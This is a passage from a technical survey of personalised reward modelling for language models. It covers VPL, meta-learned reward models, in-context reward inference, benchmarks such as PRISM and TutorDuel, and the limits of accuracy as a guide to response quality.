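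When the system selects the predictor with the lowest training loss, Proposition 2 bounds how much worse that predictor can be than the best one in the family. The bound roughly doubles, and g now includes the logarithm of 𝒩, the number of predictors needed to approximate the whole family.

An appendix gives a general upper limit on 𝒩, but it is too large to be useful. With only 10 possible users, 100 prompts and 10 possible responses, the bound on the extra loss calculated from this limit would fall below 1, the largest loss possible, only after about 490,000 raters, counting repeats. A family with few parameters would have a much smaller 𝒩, but Barreto and colleagues do not calculate it for RFM.

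Proposition 4, also in an appendix, avoids 𝒩 by assuming logistic regression on concatenated feature vectors for the user, the prompt and the two responses. This model cannot represent different tastes, because the user's features add the same amount to the log-odds whatever the responses are. They can only make someone more or less likely to pick whichever response comes first. RFM multiplies the user's weights by the response's features, so this proposition does not apply to it.

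Propositions 1 and 2 assume neither the Bradley-Terry model nor realisability. Even if no predictor in the family is correct, Proposition 2 still compares the fitted predictor with the best one in the family. But both results concern predicted choices on the kinds of pairs that people compared, so they do not bound the loss from serving the highest-scoring response.

### Estimated features, treated as known

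All three methods treat the shared features as correct once training ends. This could make PReF's estimate wrong for the earlier newcomer, whose fitted weight on detail stays near zero because the learned features leave out jokes. PReF's uncertainty about that weight, before multiplying by the radius, still falls to about 0.2 after 100 answers and 0.1 after 400, even though the weight is wrong. PReF also can't choose a question to reveal the mistake, because its features don't distinguish recipe A from recipe C, which adds jokes.

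Adding features makes such omissions less likely but requires estimating more weights for each person. With 40 answers per user on the PRISM data, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six features. The singular values of the preference table also levelled off at roughly six, so they suggest choosing the number of features by where this happens. Bose and colleagues choose it by testing predictions on held-out data. Both rules are reasonable, but neither is proven to give enough features to capture a new user's tastes.

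### From scores to responses

The step from fitted rewards to responses also has no guarantee. For the Attributes users, Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model generate several responses and returned the one with the highest personal score. For the PRISM users, they used the scores to guide a smaller model during generation. Barreto and colleagues selected from up to 40 responses per prompt. Judged by the simulated users' true rewards, RFM's selections beat those of the single reward model more often as the number of candidates grew.

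None of these systems accounts for uncertainty when it picks a response. PReF already computes the matrix H needed for a pessimistic choice, but uses it only to choose which questions to ask.

Bose and colleagues did not test generated responses. They propose training one language model for each shared feature and combining the models' probabilities using the user's weights. If each model were exactly optimal for its feature, raising its probability for each whole response to the power of the user's weight and multiplying the results across models would give the ideal policy under the drift penalty. But language models write one token at a time, and combining their probabilities at each token generally produces a different distribution over whole responses.

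## Learned user encoders, meta-learning and in-context adaptation: VPL and its successors

LoRe, PReF and RFM estimate a new user's weights by fitting them to that user's answers. Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces this fit with an encoder, a neural network that maps the answers to a numerical code for the user. A second network computes rewards from the code, which it can use in any way a network can represent, not only as a list of weights. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* and claim no theorem for it.

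### From a user's answers to a reward

VPL computes a reward in five steps.

1. Take a few comparisons by one user, at most eight in the language experiments.
2. Use a pre-trained language model to turn each response, together with its prompt, into a vector.
3. Feed these vectors and the user's choices to the encoder. For each entry of the code z, it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ².
4. Draw z from the normal distribution with those means and variances.
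5. Feed z and the vector for a new response to the reward network, which outputs r(response, z).

Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) − β·KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is the usual log-probability of a choice, except that the rewards now depend on the code. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution for this user, and p is a prior shared by all users. The KL divergence measures how far q is from p. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, each entry of the code contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero when μ = 0 and σ² = 1, so the entry then contains no information about the user. An entry with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25 contributes 2.3. A larger β penalizes the encoder more for putting information about the user in the code.

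With β = 1, the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the choice under the prior, which is the usual reason for training this way. But Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 in one language experiment and to 0 in the others. At β = 0 the bound no longer holds, and nothing stops the encoder's variances from shrinking towards zero, so they need not measure uncertainty about the user. A later implementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the variance to zero during evaluation.

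Poddar and colleagues also found that different codes led to rewards on very different scales, which made it harder to train one policy for all users. They replace each option's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to others in the data, which amounts to a Borda count for a single user. Suppose one user's rewards for two responses are 1 and 0, and another's are 10 and 0. The gaps become 0.23 and 0.5 (counting each response's comparison with itself as half a win), so the second gap is about twice the first instead of ten times. The change preserves the ranking of responses to a prompt but alters the trade-off between reward and the drift penalty.

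### What the experiments tested

In simulated navigation and household tasks, policies trained with VPL reached users' preferred goals more often than those trained on a pooled reward. Choosing informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance. The language experiments measured only how often the reward model predicted a choice correctly.

| Data | Language model | Single reward model | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
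|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two user types | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four user types | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| UltraFeedback, two user types | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |

All these users were artificial. In Pets, both groups liked birds best and rabbits least but disagreed about dogs and cats. In the UltraFeedback data with two types, one type always picked the response with the higher existing score for helpfulness, and the other picked the one with the higher score for honesty. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two types agreed, so a single reward model could be right only half the time.

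Inferring the user's type is easy here because every question separates the two types and nobody makes mistakes, so one answer is enough in principle. The questions also came from a small fixed set (100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2). An encoder could therefore learn which answer to each question indicates which type, without being able to interpret answers to new questions.

VPL still beat the other methods when a quarter of the answers given to the encoder were wrong. When half were wrong, which made them uninformative, it did about as well as a single reward model. It also matched a single model when all users had the same preferences (77.2% against 77.0%).

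### Why a good fit need not recover the user

Even a perfect fit doesn't determine what a code means. If we reverse the sign of every code and change the reward network to compensate, every reward stays the same, and so does the KL term under a standard normal prior. A code of 1.5 might mean "likes detail" after one training run and "dislikes detail" after the next. This doesn't affect the responses users receive, but it would mislead a researcher who compared codes between runs.

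The rewards themselves can also be ambiguous, which is a more serious problem. Suppose every training comparison pairs a short recipe that has no personal story with a long recipe that has one. Two reward networks could explain the choices. The first multiplies the user's code by 1 if the recipe is short, and the second multiplies it by 1 if the recipe has no story. The table shows the rewards for a cook whose code is 1.

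| Recipe | Short | No story | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both networks predict that this cook picks P over Q 73% of the time, and their predictions for every other cook match too. The codes are identical, so the KL terms are as well. But for the new pair R and S, the first network gives R a 73% chance and the second gives S a 73% chance, so one of them will select the wrong recipe. The variance of the code doesn't reflect this, because it measures uncertainty about the cook, and the uncertainty here is about the reward network.

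Three other problems can arise even when the data are enough to determine the rewards. The reward network may not use the code. The encoder may output the wrong code for a kind of user absent from the training data. And training may stop before reaching the best fit, because the objective is non-convex in the parameters of both networks.

| Problem | Effect on responses |
|---|---|
| Codes change meaning but rewards do not | None |
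| Two models fit the data but rank new responses differently | Wrong choices among those responses |
| Rewards do not depend on the code | Everybody gets the same ranking |
| The encoder outputs the wrong code for an unfamiliar user | That user gets responses suited to somebody else |
| Training stops short of the best fit | Anything from no effect to a useless reward model |

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), VPL's training broke down in two simulated control environments, where its encoder began to output undefined values instead of codes.

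The design of the reward network can also rule out personalisation. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a version of VPL in which the code adds an adjustment to the scores of options A and B. As written, this adjustment does not depend on the content of the responses, so it can represent a habit of picking the first option but not a preference for short recipes.

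### When the code stops mattering

The training objective can be highest when the reward network doesn't use the code. Suppose half the cooks always want recipe A and half always want B. If the network predicts 50% for everybody, the average log-probability is −0.69 and the KL term is zero. If the encoder instead gives the two groups codes of 2 and −2, each with a variance of 0.25, the predictions can be almost perfect. The log-probability is then about zero, but the KL divergence is 2.3. The total is −2.3 with β = 1, which is worse than −0.69, but −0.23 with β = 0.1, which is better.

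If the system uses each code to predict only one comparison, as in the language experiments, then at β = 1 no code can achieve a higher objective than a single reward model that reproduces the pooled choice rates. The objective cannot exceed the log of the choice's probability averaged over the prior, and such a reward model already achieves the highest possible value.

In practice the code can lose its influence even when the penalty on it is tiny. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL with a penalty weight β between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. With four user types, no code entry varied noticeably between users for either language model at any β they tried. VPL predicted 57.0% of choices correctly on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 57.1% for a single reward model.

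Statisticians call this posterior collapse. Kim and Kim suggest that it happens because text preferences are hard to compress into a code and because the reward network can already predict many choices from the text alone. Once the network stops using the code, only the KL term of the objective affects the encoder, so even a tiny β pulls every user's distribution towards the prior.

A code that varies between users may still be useless. With two user types and Llama 3.1 8B, 91% of the entries varied at a middle value of β and none did at the smallest. The accuracies were 62.7% and 62.5%, while the single reward model scored 62.6%. (These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for UltraFeedback, since a single model could not have scored above 50% on pairs that the two types always dispute.)

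To prevent collapse, Kim and Kim create an imaginary opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's choices. They add a penalty that trains the encoder to give the two users codes with opposite means and equal variances. Their full method also uses a more flexible distribution for the code and feeds the code to the reward network differently. With four types, the full method reached 61.6% accuracy on the smaller model, and 82% of the code entries varied. Adding only the penalty to VPL raised the share of varying entries from 0% to 46%, but raised accuracy by just half a point.

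Kim and Kim prove several lemmas about how closely the predictions for a user mirror those for the user's imaginary opposite. They show that their method has a smaller upper bound on the mirroring error than a standard alternative, but the error itself may not be smaller. Mirroring also does not identify a user's tastes. Both networks in the recipe example mirror exactly, since a code of −1 reverses every preference.

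*VISTA* (2026) repairs a poor code from the encoder more directly. It starts from the encoder's output and refines it with 100 optimisation steps on the user's own survey answers, keeping the reward network fixed. This brings back the separate fit for each user that the encoder was meant to replace. The extra steps can correct the encoder's mistakes about a new user, but not errors in the reward network.

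### Learning where to start

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) drops the encoder and returns to modeling each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared functions. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the starting point for each user's weights so that they can be adapted from a few answers. The method repeats four steps.

1. Draw a small group of training users and split each user's comparisons into two sets.
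2. For each user, start from the shared weights w₀ and take a gradient step to fit the first set.
3. Measure how well the adapted weights predict the second set.
4. Update w₀ and the shared functions to improve those predictions, with more emphasis on users who are hard to predict.

A good starting point helps typical users but slows adaptation for unusual ones. Suppose most cooks have a weight of 1 on detail, and the system starts there. A typical cook needs no adaptation. A cook who prefers less detail picks the plainer of two recipes, and gradient steps of size 0.5 on that answer take the fitted weight from 1 to 0.63, 0.31, 0.02 and then −0.23. The system needs four steps to get the sign right, but would need only one from a starting weight of zero. The extra emphasis on hard users is meant to limit this problem.

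Cai and colleagues tested MRM on choices by real people. The table shows accuracy for users not included in training, averaged over 20 random splits.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| MRM, older text features | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| MRM, newer text features | 65.2% | 69.6% |

VPL did no better than a single reward model on either dataset. The ten-point advantage on PRISM reported in LoRe's own paper also disappeared, though the two papers selected users differently. MRM's main results use features from a newer reward model than most of its competitors used. With the older features, its advantage over the single model was 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on the Reddit summaries.

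It is unclear how much of that small advantage comes from personalisation. MRM used only two shared functions, so a user's ranking depends on the direction of a two-dimensional weight vector. Training took one personal step with Adam, an optimiser whose first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. The learning rate on PRISM was 0.001. If Adam starts afresh for each user, as the paper's description suggests, everybody's weights stay within about 0.001 of the starting point, and users' rewards hardly differ unless the shared functions have very large values. The ablation tests do not include the obvious check of using the starting weights with no personal step.

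MRM's accuracy also varied widely between people. For the worst-predicted 10% of new PRISM users, it was right only 37.9% of the time. MRM probably did badly on some of these users by chance, since each had few test comparisons, but a system that relied on such predictions could serve them worse than one that ignored their answers.

Cai and colleagues prove no theorem. They assume that users are independent draws from one population, and their training includes the fit to each user's answers, as the bound of Barreto and colleagues requires. A guarantee would still need a fixed number of answers per user, a usable measure of the size of the model family, and an optimiser that finds the lowest loss. It would also have to account for MRM's extra emphasis on hard users, since MRM does not minimise the average loss. It would cover only predicted choices, not generated responses, which Cai and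 colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

### Inferring a user from examples in the input

A transformer can adapt to examples in its input without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies whether a transformer can infer a user's reward function in this way from a list of that user's comparisons. The paper proves a negative result for binary choices and a positive one for choices with response times.

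Both results assume known features, linear rewards and the Bradley-Terry model. The training users' weight vectors come from a population distribution, and the feature differences x come from another distribution that is the same for everybody. The architecture is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified transformer layer with one trainable matrix U. Let cᵢ be +1 if the user picks the first response in comparison i and −1 otherwise. For a new pair with feature difference x, the layer predicts that the user picks the first response with probability

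σ(s·Ux), where s is the average of cᵢxᵢ over the user's N comparisons.

Theorem 1 shows that the expected loss has a unique minimum if the features and U are bounded and both the feature differences and the users' expected summaries s vary in every direction. This minimum approaches its limit at a rate of 1/N. Theorem 2 shows that, for some feature distributions and populations, the choice probabilities predicted at this minimum remain wrong for some users, even with unlimited comparisons in training and from those users.

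To see why, suppose a cook has weights of 4 for detail and 1 for warnings, and half the comparisons differ by one unit of detail and half by one unit of warnings. With many comparisons, s approaches (0.48, 0.23), so detail looks about twice as important as warnings instead of four times. This happens because choice rates level off for strong preferences, and no fixed matrix can undo it for every user. Suppose U scales both features equally, as it would for a population that is symmetric in the two. If one recipe has one more unit of detail than another but three fewer units of warnings, its true advantage is 4 − 3 = 1, yet the layer predicts that the cook prefers the other recipe.

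The theorem of Sun and colleagues covers only the one-layer model, so it doesn't support their conclusion that adaptation from binary choices is "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data". When the feature differences vary in every direction, each weight vector gives a different expected s, so unlimited comparisons determine the user's weights. Ordinary logistic regression recovers them, as in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues. A deeper network that carried out logistic regression could do the same.

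The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to answer. In psychology's drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence for the two options accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and people decide faster when the rewards differ more. Under this model, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly twice the reward difference. When the difference is 1, the average choice is 0.462 and the average response time is 0.231, which gives a ratio of 2. When the difference is 3, the averages are 0.905 and 0.151, which gives a ratio of 6. Because this relationship is linear, a single matrix is enough.

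With this extra signal, Corollary 1 covers a new user with any weight vector, even one outside the training population. If the user makes M comparisons, the expected squared error in the predicted ratio is at most of order

1/M + 1/N + 1/K + 1/√(NK).

The result requires the training users to be diverse. The new user's pairs must also have the same feature distribution as the training pairs, because the best U depends on that distribution.

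The main obstacle to using this result for personalisation is that the bound goes to zero only if K grows, where K is the number of people with identical reward functions who answer each question. One person could answer each question K times, but might remember earlier answers. With many answers to the same question, response times are not essential, because the log-odds of the choice rate also give the reward difference. RL-LOW estimates it this way.

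Sun and colleagues tested the one-layer model and GPT-2 on artificial users. The table shows accuracy for users from the training population and from a different one.

| Model and data | Familiar population | Unfamiliar population |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| One layer, with response times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, with response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

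GPT-2's drop in accuracy from 92.5% to 69.4% is an example of a learned inference procedure failing on unfamiliar users. Using response times largely prevented the drop but lowered accuracy for familiar users.

A second test used 42 people's real choices between pairs of foods. With 16 examples, using response times raised accuracy for an unfamiliar group from 63.1% to 70.5%. The features were each participant's own ratings of the foods, so the model started with direct information about their tastes. Response times for long texts would also depend on reading speed and interruptions, and the theorem does not account for either.

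### User embeddings and merged models

Another well-known method, P-RLHF by Li and colleagues, avoids the encoder. As Poddar and colleagues describe it, P-RLHF maps information about a user to a learned vector, or embedding, which the reward model takes as input. A guarantee for P-RLHF would need many of the assumptions in Park and colleagues' theorem, including user diversity and an exact joint fit. It would also need a way to estimate a new user's embedding. If the embedding depends only on facts about the user, two people with the same facts get the same rewards, as in LoCo-RLHF.

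Personalized Soups, by Jang and colleagues, divides preferences into separate objectives, trains a model for each, and merges the models' parameters to suit a user. A guarantee would have to show that comparisons are enough to learn how much the user values each objective, and that the merged model is nearly the best one for that mixture. The second part is difficult because averaging models' parameters doesn't generally average their outputs. For example, if a model's output is the product of two parameters, models with parameters (3, 1) and (1, 3) both output 3, but their average, (2, 2), outputs 4. Merging can still work well if the models remain close to a common starting point, but a theorem would have to bound the error.

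### The case for flexible methods

Defenders of these methods can reply that a theorem is of little use when its assumptions are false. If people's tastes are not weighted sums of a shared set of features, a flexible network may predict their choices better than a method whose guarantees assume they are.

A system also doesn't need to recover a code to predict choices, and it can predict them well even if its code is meaningless. Suppose researchers freeze a trained system and test it on one held-out choice from each of 2,000 randomly chosen new users. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the measured accuracy is within about 3 percentage points of the accuracy for the whole population with 95% probability. This holds without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, realisability, or anything about how training went. A method with proven guarantees can still do badly on this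 test if its assumptions fail.

The test certifies an average over people and over the kinds of pairs in the test. It gives little information about any one person, because ten held-out choices from a single user give a margin of about 43 points by the same inequality. It also does not cover responses unlike those in the test pairs. In the recipe example, both networks would pass a test of pairs like P and Q, although one ranks R and S wrongly.

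Researchers could close much of this gap by showing each new user a response from the personalised system beside one from a system without personalisation, in random order, and recording which the user prefers. With 2,000 users, the same 3-point margin would apply to the win rate, and the result would cover the encoder, the reward network and the policy together. None of the language experiments with VPL, Kim and Kim's method or MRM included such a test. The evidence that flexible encoders better predict real people's choices is also weak so far, since VPL did not beat a single reward model in the comparison by Cai and colleagues.

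## Tests on preference data: Rezk and colleagues, and TutorDuel

A correct theorem about learning from comparisons only describes what happens when its assumptions hold, so no experiment can refute it. An experiment can show that an assumption is false for some group of users, in which case the theorem does not apply to them. It can also show that users lose far less than the bound allows, which means the constants are loose. If every assumption holds and users still lose more than the bound allows, either the proof contains a mistake or the software differs from the algorithm in the theorem.

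With realistic amounts of data, the existing bounds are too weak for such a test to contradict them. In the earlier example, the bound of Park and colleagues exceeded the largest possible loss when a user had made 50 comparisons. New users in one version of the PRISM dataset made only 14.5 on average, so no possible result would violate the bound. Tests on preference data are more useful for checking assumptions and comparing methods.

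### How many choices users supply

PRISM contains choices that real people made during conversations with AI assistants. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, divided these people into training users and new users. The conversations all differ, so two people rarely judge the same pair of responses. This makes it harder to learn what users share, which a system must mostly rely on when it has only about 20 comparisons per person.

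PersonalLLM avoids the shortage by using artificial users, whose choices researchers can calculate for all 28 pairs of responses to each prompt. Researchers also know these users' true rewards, so they can measure suboptimality directly, which is impossible with PRISM. But ten shared features (the scores of ten reward models) are always enough to describe these users' rewards, so PersonalLLM can't show whether real people's tastes have such a simple structure.

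The PRISM data used for PReF mix the two approaches, with a language model choosing on behalf of the participants. Rezk and colleagues found that the data contain exactly 50 simulated users for each of 1,809 pairs.

| Data | Users | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, training users | 1,232 people | 22.1 on average |
| PRISM, new users | 139 people | 14.5 on average |
| PRISM as relabelled for PReF | 1,200 simulated users | 75.4 on average |
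| PersonalLLM | Any number of artificial users | Over 280,000 possible |

### From accurate reward models to better text

Rezk and colleagues tested whether reward models that predict choices well also lead to better responses. They retrained LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and several simpler methods on PRISM, on a dataset of Reddit summaries with what they call simple binary style preferences, and on Pref-LaMP, which they built from researchers' abstracts and titles. In Pref-LaMP, the "preferred" response is the title the researcher wrote, and the "rejected" one is the title of a similar paper.

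Training a separate language model for every user would cost too much, so they used reward-guided decoding. At each step, the system takes the language model's most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

log-probability + λ × reward of the text so far,

where λ sets the influence of the reward model. Besides the reward model's own accuracy, they measured policy accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs that the combined score ranks correctly. For Pref-LaMP they also measured how many words the generated title shares with the researcher's own title, using a standard score called ROUGE-1.

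The table shows results for new users. The policy accuracies and ROUGE-1 scores come from the largest language model tested on each dataset.

| Method | Reddit, reward model | Reddit, policy | PRISM, reward model | Pref-LaMP, reward model | Pref-LaMP, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 64.6% | – | – | 45.5 |
| Single reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% | 64.5% | 85.0% | 46.0 |
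| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% | 56.5% | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% | 62.7% | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% | 60.3% | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| PAL | 87.0% | – | 62.5% | 53.8% | – |

Personalisation clearly helped on the Reddit summaries. LoRe predicted choices better than the single reward model, and it kept that advantage on the combined score. PAL's reward model was even more accurate, but it does not support this kind of decoding.

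On PRISM, the single reward model beat every personalised method. Its lead over PReF on the full test set was only 1.8 points. The larger lead in the paper's main text, 77.9% against at most 74.3%, comes from one comparison per new user. With 139 comparisons in total, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points.

Personalised models can also outperform a single model when both are poor. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried the clustering approach of Park and colleagues on 21 annotators of Reddit summaries. Models for two groups of annotators scored 53.2% and 52.7%, against 52.1% for a pooled model. The figures are preliminary and have no error bars, and all three models did little better than guessing.

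In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the highest-scoring frontier model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain. So the single model's lead on PRISM does not mean that general-purpose models already capture personal taste.

### Why accuracy was a poor guide

The methods ranked quite differently by reward-model accuracy than by policy accuracy. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. For these two rankings, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 on the Reddit summaries and from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, depending on the size of the language model. Rezk and colleagues conclude that accuracy cannot guide the choice of a reward model.

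The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Only eight methods on each dataset had both a reward-model accuracy and a policy accuracy. With eight pairs of unrelated values, τ has a standard error of about 0.29, so a moderate relationship could easily produce the same results as no relationship. Rezk and colleagues also describe a "complete ranking inversion" on PRISM, where VPL had the highest policy accuracy despite a less accurate reward model. But VPL's largest lead over the single reward model was 1.9 points, which is fewer than three of the 139 comparisons. With the two largest language models, the single reward model was slightly ahead.

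On Pref-LaMP, LoRe's reward model was about 19 points less accurate than the single one, yet both led to a ROUGE-1 score of 46.0. The choice between them evidently made little difference to the titles, possibly because the researchers chose λ partly by ROUGE-1, which favours a small λ whenever a larger one would make the titles worse.

Pref-LaMP doesn't test personal taste very directly, though. The rejected title belongs to another paper, so a model can often identify the right title from the abstract without knowing anything about the researcher. This may largely explain the single model's 85.0% accuracy.

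A simpler method, with no reward model, produced the best titles. The researchers put eight of the user's earlier examples in the prompt, choosing those most similar to the new abstract. Compared with using the language model alone, this raised ROUGE-1 from 45.5 to 48.9 for a 7-billion-parameter model but lowered it slightly, from 40.3 to 40.0, for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Part of the improvement could come from learning what titles in that field look like. Examples from a different researcher in the same field would have been a useful control.

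Evaluations can hide such problems if the same reward model both guides the text and scores it. When the single reward model scored the outputs it had guided from a 7-billion-parameter model, it rated them above ordinary outputs 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.5. Testing against a held-out comparison by a user would avoid this circularity.

Rezk and colleagues attribute the gap between earlier claims and their own results to three causes: released code that doesn't reproduce published results, missing comparisons with a single reward model, and datasets that aren't comparable. For example, LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce the published PRISM results because of a problem in preparing the dataset, which may explain why LoRe's ten-point advantage disappeared in the later test by Cai and colleagues. But the new tests also differ from the original methods. The published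 LoRe starts from an existing reward model, whereas Rezk and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model without one.

They suggest another reason why accurate reward models can guide text generation badly. Reward-guided decoding needs scores for unfinished responses, but most reward models are trained only on complete ones. A model that scores finished recipes accurately may not correctly rank the openings "First, warm" and "You will need". This can't be the whole explanation, because a method that trains on individual tokens had similar problems.

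None of this contradicts the earlier theorems. The ones that bound a user's loss assume that the system finds the policy or response with the highest fitted or pessimistic reward, and choosing one token at a time generally doesn't do that.

### Learning a prior over students: TutorDuel

A system can avoid the difficulties of decoding by choosing among a few fixed ways of answering. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduced TutorDuel, a benchmark in which a tutor can answer in six styles, including a rigorous proof, worked examples and a short cheat-sheet. Students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For each question, the system shows answers in two styles and the student picks one. A language model plays each student from a written profile.

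Each combination of style and question has seven features. Six indicate the style, and the seventh is another model's score for how well the style suits the question. A student's preferences are therefore a vector of seven weights.

The algorithm, CODuel, learns how these weights vary between students and uses that knowledge to adapt faster to new ones.

1. After each session, it fits a mixture of normal distributions to the weights of all earlier students. This mixture is the prior for the next student, with some probability left for a student unlike any before.
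2. After each choice, it updates its estimate of the current student's weights.
3. It picks the pair of styles with the lowest expected regret, counting both the current question and the rest of the session. A pair that costs more now can be worthwhile if the student's choice will reveal a lot.
4. It uses the prior only while the prior has been predicting students' choices better than a system that learns each student from scratch. Puech and colleagues call this check the evidence gate.

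CODuel also adjusts the seventh feature as it learns which styles students prefer for which questions.

The study measures strong regret, which adds the losses from both responses and is twice the average regret defined in the first section. The two responses must use different styles, so even a system that knew the student perfectly would have a strong regret equal to the gap between the best style and the second best. Excess regret is strong regret minus this unavoidable loss. The table shows how much of the excess regret from random pairs each method removes, for three groups of 350 students who were not used in the design.

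| Method | Eight new profiles | Students with combined traits | Combined traits plus quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair of styles for everybody | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| CODuel without earlier sessions | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Best competing method | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Per-user linear oracle | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The per-user linear oracle uses the best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight. CODuel achieves 54% to 57% of the oracle's improvement. Even the oracle leaves 15% to 19% of the excess regret, because seven features do not capture everything these students want. Having to learn the weights from 24 answers leaves another 36 to 37 percentage points, so it is a bigger problem for these students than the limits of the linear model.

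Learning from earlier students' choices reduced CODuel's excess regret. Compared with the version that learned each student from scratch, its excess regret was 14% to 16% lower in the first quarter of arrivals and 27% to 31% lower in the last quarter.

The main weakness is that no real students took part. Two authors judged 204 comparisons on behalf of the described students and agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The language model agreed with one of them 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, so it imitates the profiles about as well as another reader would. This agreement doesn't show that real students with such profiles would choose the same way. CODuel also came first when a different model judged every comparison.

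Puech and colleagues prove no regret bound for CODuel and no guarantee that earlier sessions will not harm a new student.

### A simulator where the assumptions hold

The same study includes a numerical simulator with eight known features, linear rewards and Bradley-Terry choices. CODuel's assumptions about choices hold exactly in the simulator, but only approximately in TutorDuel. The table compares CODuel with the version that learns each user from scratch.

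| Population | Reduction in excess regret from earlier sessions |
|---|---|
| Simulator, two types of user | 76% to 85% |
| Simulator, eight types of user | 33% to 64% |
| Simulator, continuous variation between users | 24% to 28% |
| TutorDuel, eight new profiles | 26% |
| TutorDuel, 350 different students | 23% and 25% |

Earlier sessions help most when users fall into a few types, because a handful of answers is then enough to recognise a user's type. When users vary continuously, earlier sessions help about as much in TutorDuel as in the simulator. When there are eight types of user, they help less in TutorDuel than in the simulator, perhaps because real text makes the types harder to recognise. The two settings also differ in their features, noise and number of questions, so the gap can't be attributed to a wrong model alone.

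The assumption that students fall into types was unnecessary for the most varied groups. When the researchers replaced the mixture with a single normal distribution, excess regret fell by 2.2% and 2.4% in the two groups of 350 different students, but rose by 7.0% in the group with eight profiles.

The simulator also provides a negative control, a population whose weights follow no pattern. Data from earlier users then gives no useful information about the next one, so learning a prior from it can only do harm. CODuel's excess regret was within 1% of that of the version without earlier sessions. Removing the evidence gate raised excess regret by 13%. Every competing method that shared information between users had 48% to 207% more excess regret than learning each user from scratch.

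In a second control, the researchers shuffled the six style labels separately for each TutorDuel student, so a taste for proofs in one student might correspond to a taste for cheat-sheets in another. CODuel again stayed within 1% of learning from scratch.

These controls do not test the shared features in Park and colleagues' theorem. Users in the first control still value the same eight features, and the system knows those features from the start. The users' weights lack a pattern, but Park and colleagues never assume one.

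### Do people choose as the model assumes?

The Bradley-Terry model allows people to change their minds when they repeat a comparison, and more often when the two responses are close in reward. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small test of this. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. As the model predicts, they were more consistent when they had originally called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

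The repeat rate also limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose that a person's two answers are independent, have the same probabilities, and change only by switching to the other response. If the person picks their favourite with probability p, they repeat themselves with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. If p varies between questions, the average chance of picking the favourite is lower than 0.8 for the same repeat rate. So even a perfect personal reward model would predict at most 80% of these choices correctly. With so few comparisons, though, this ceiling could plausibly be anywhere between 69% and 88%.

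Agreement between different people is a separate measure from the repeat rate. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. We can't subtract this figure from the repeat rate to find how much of the disagreement is lasting, because the two rates come from different people and tasks. The method of Saravanan and colleagues needs both rates for the same questions and population.

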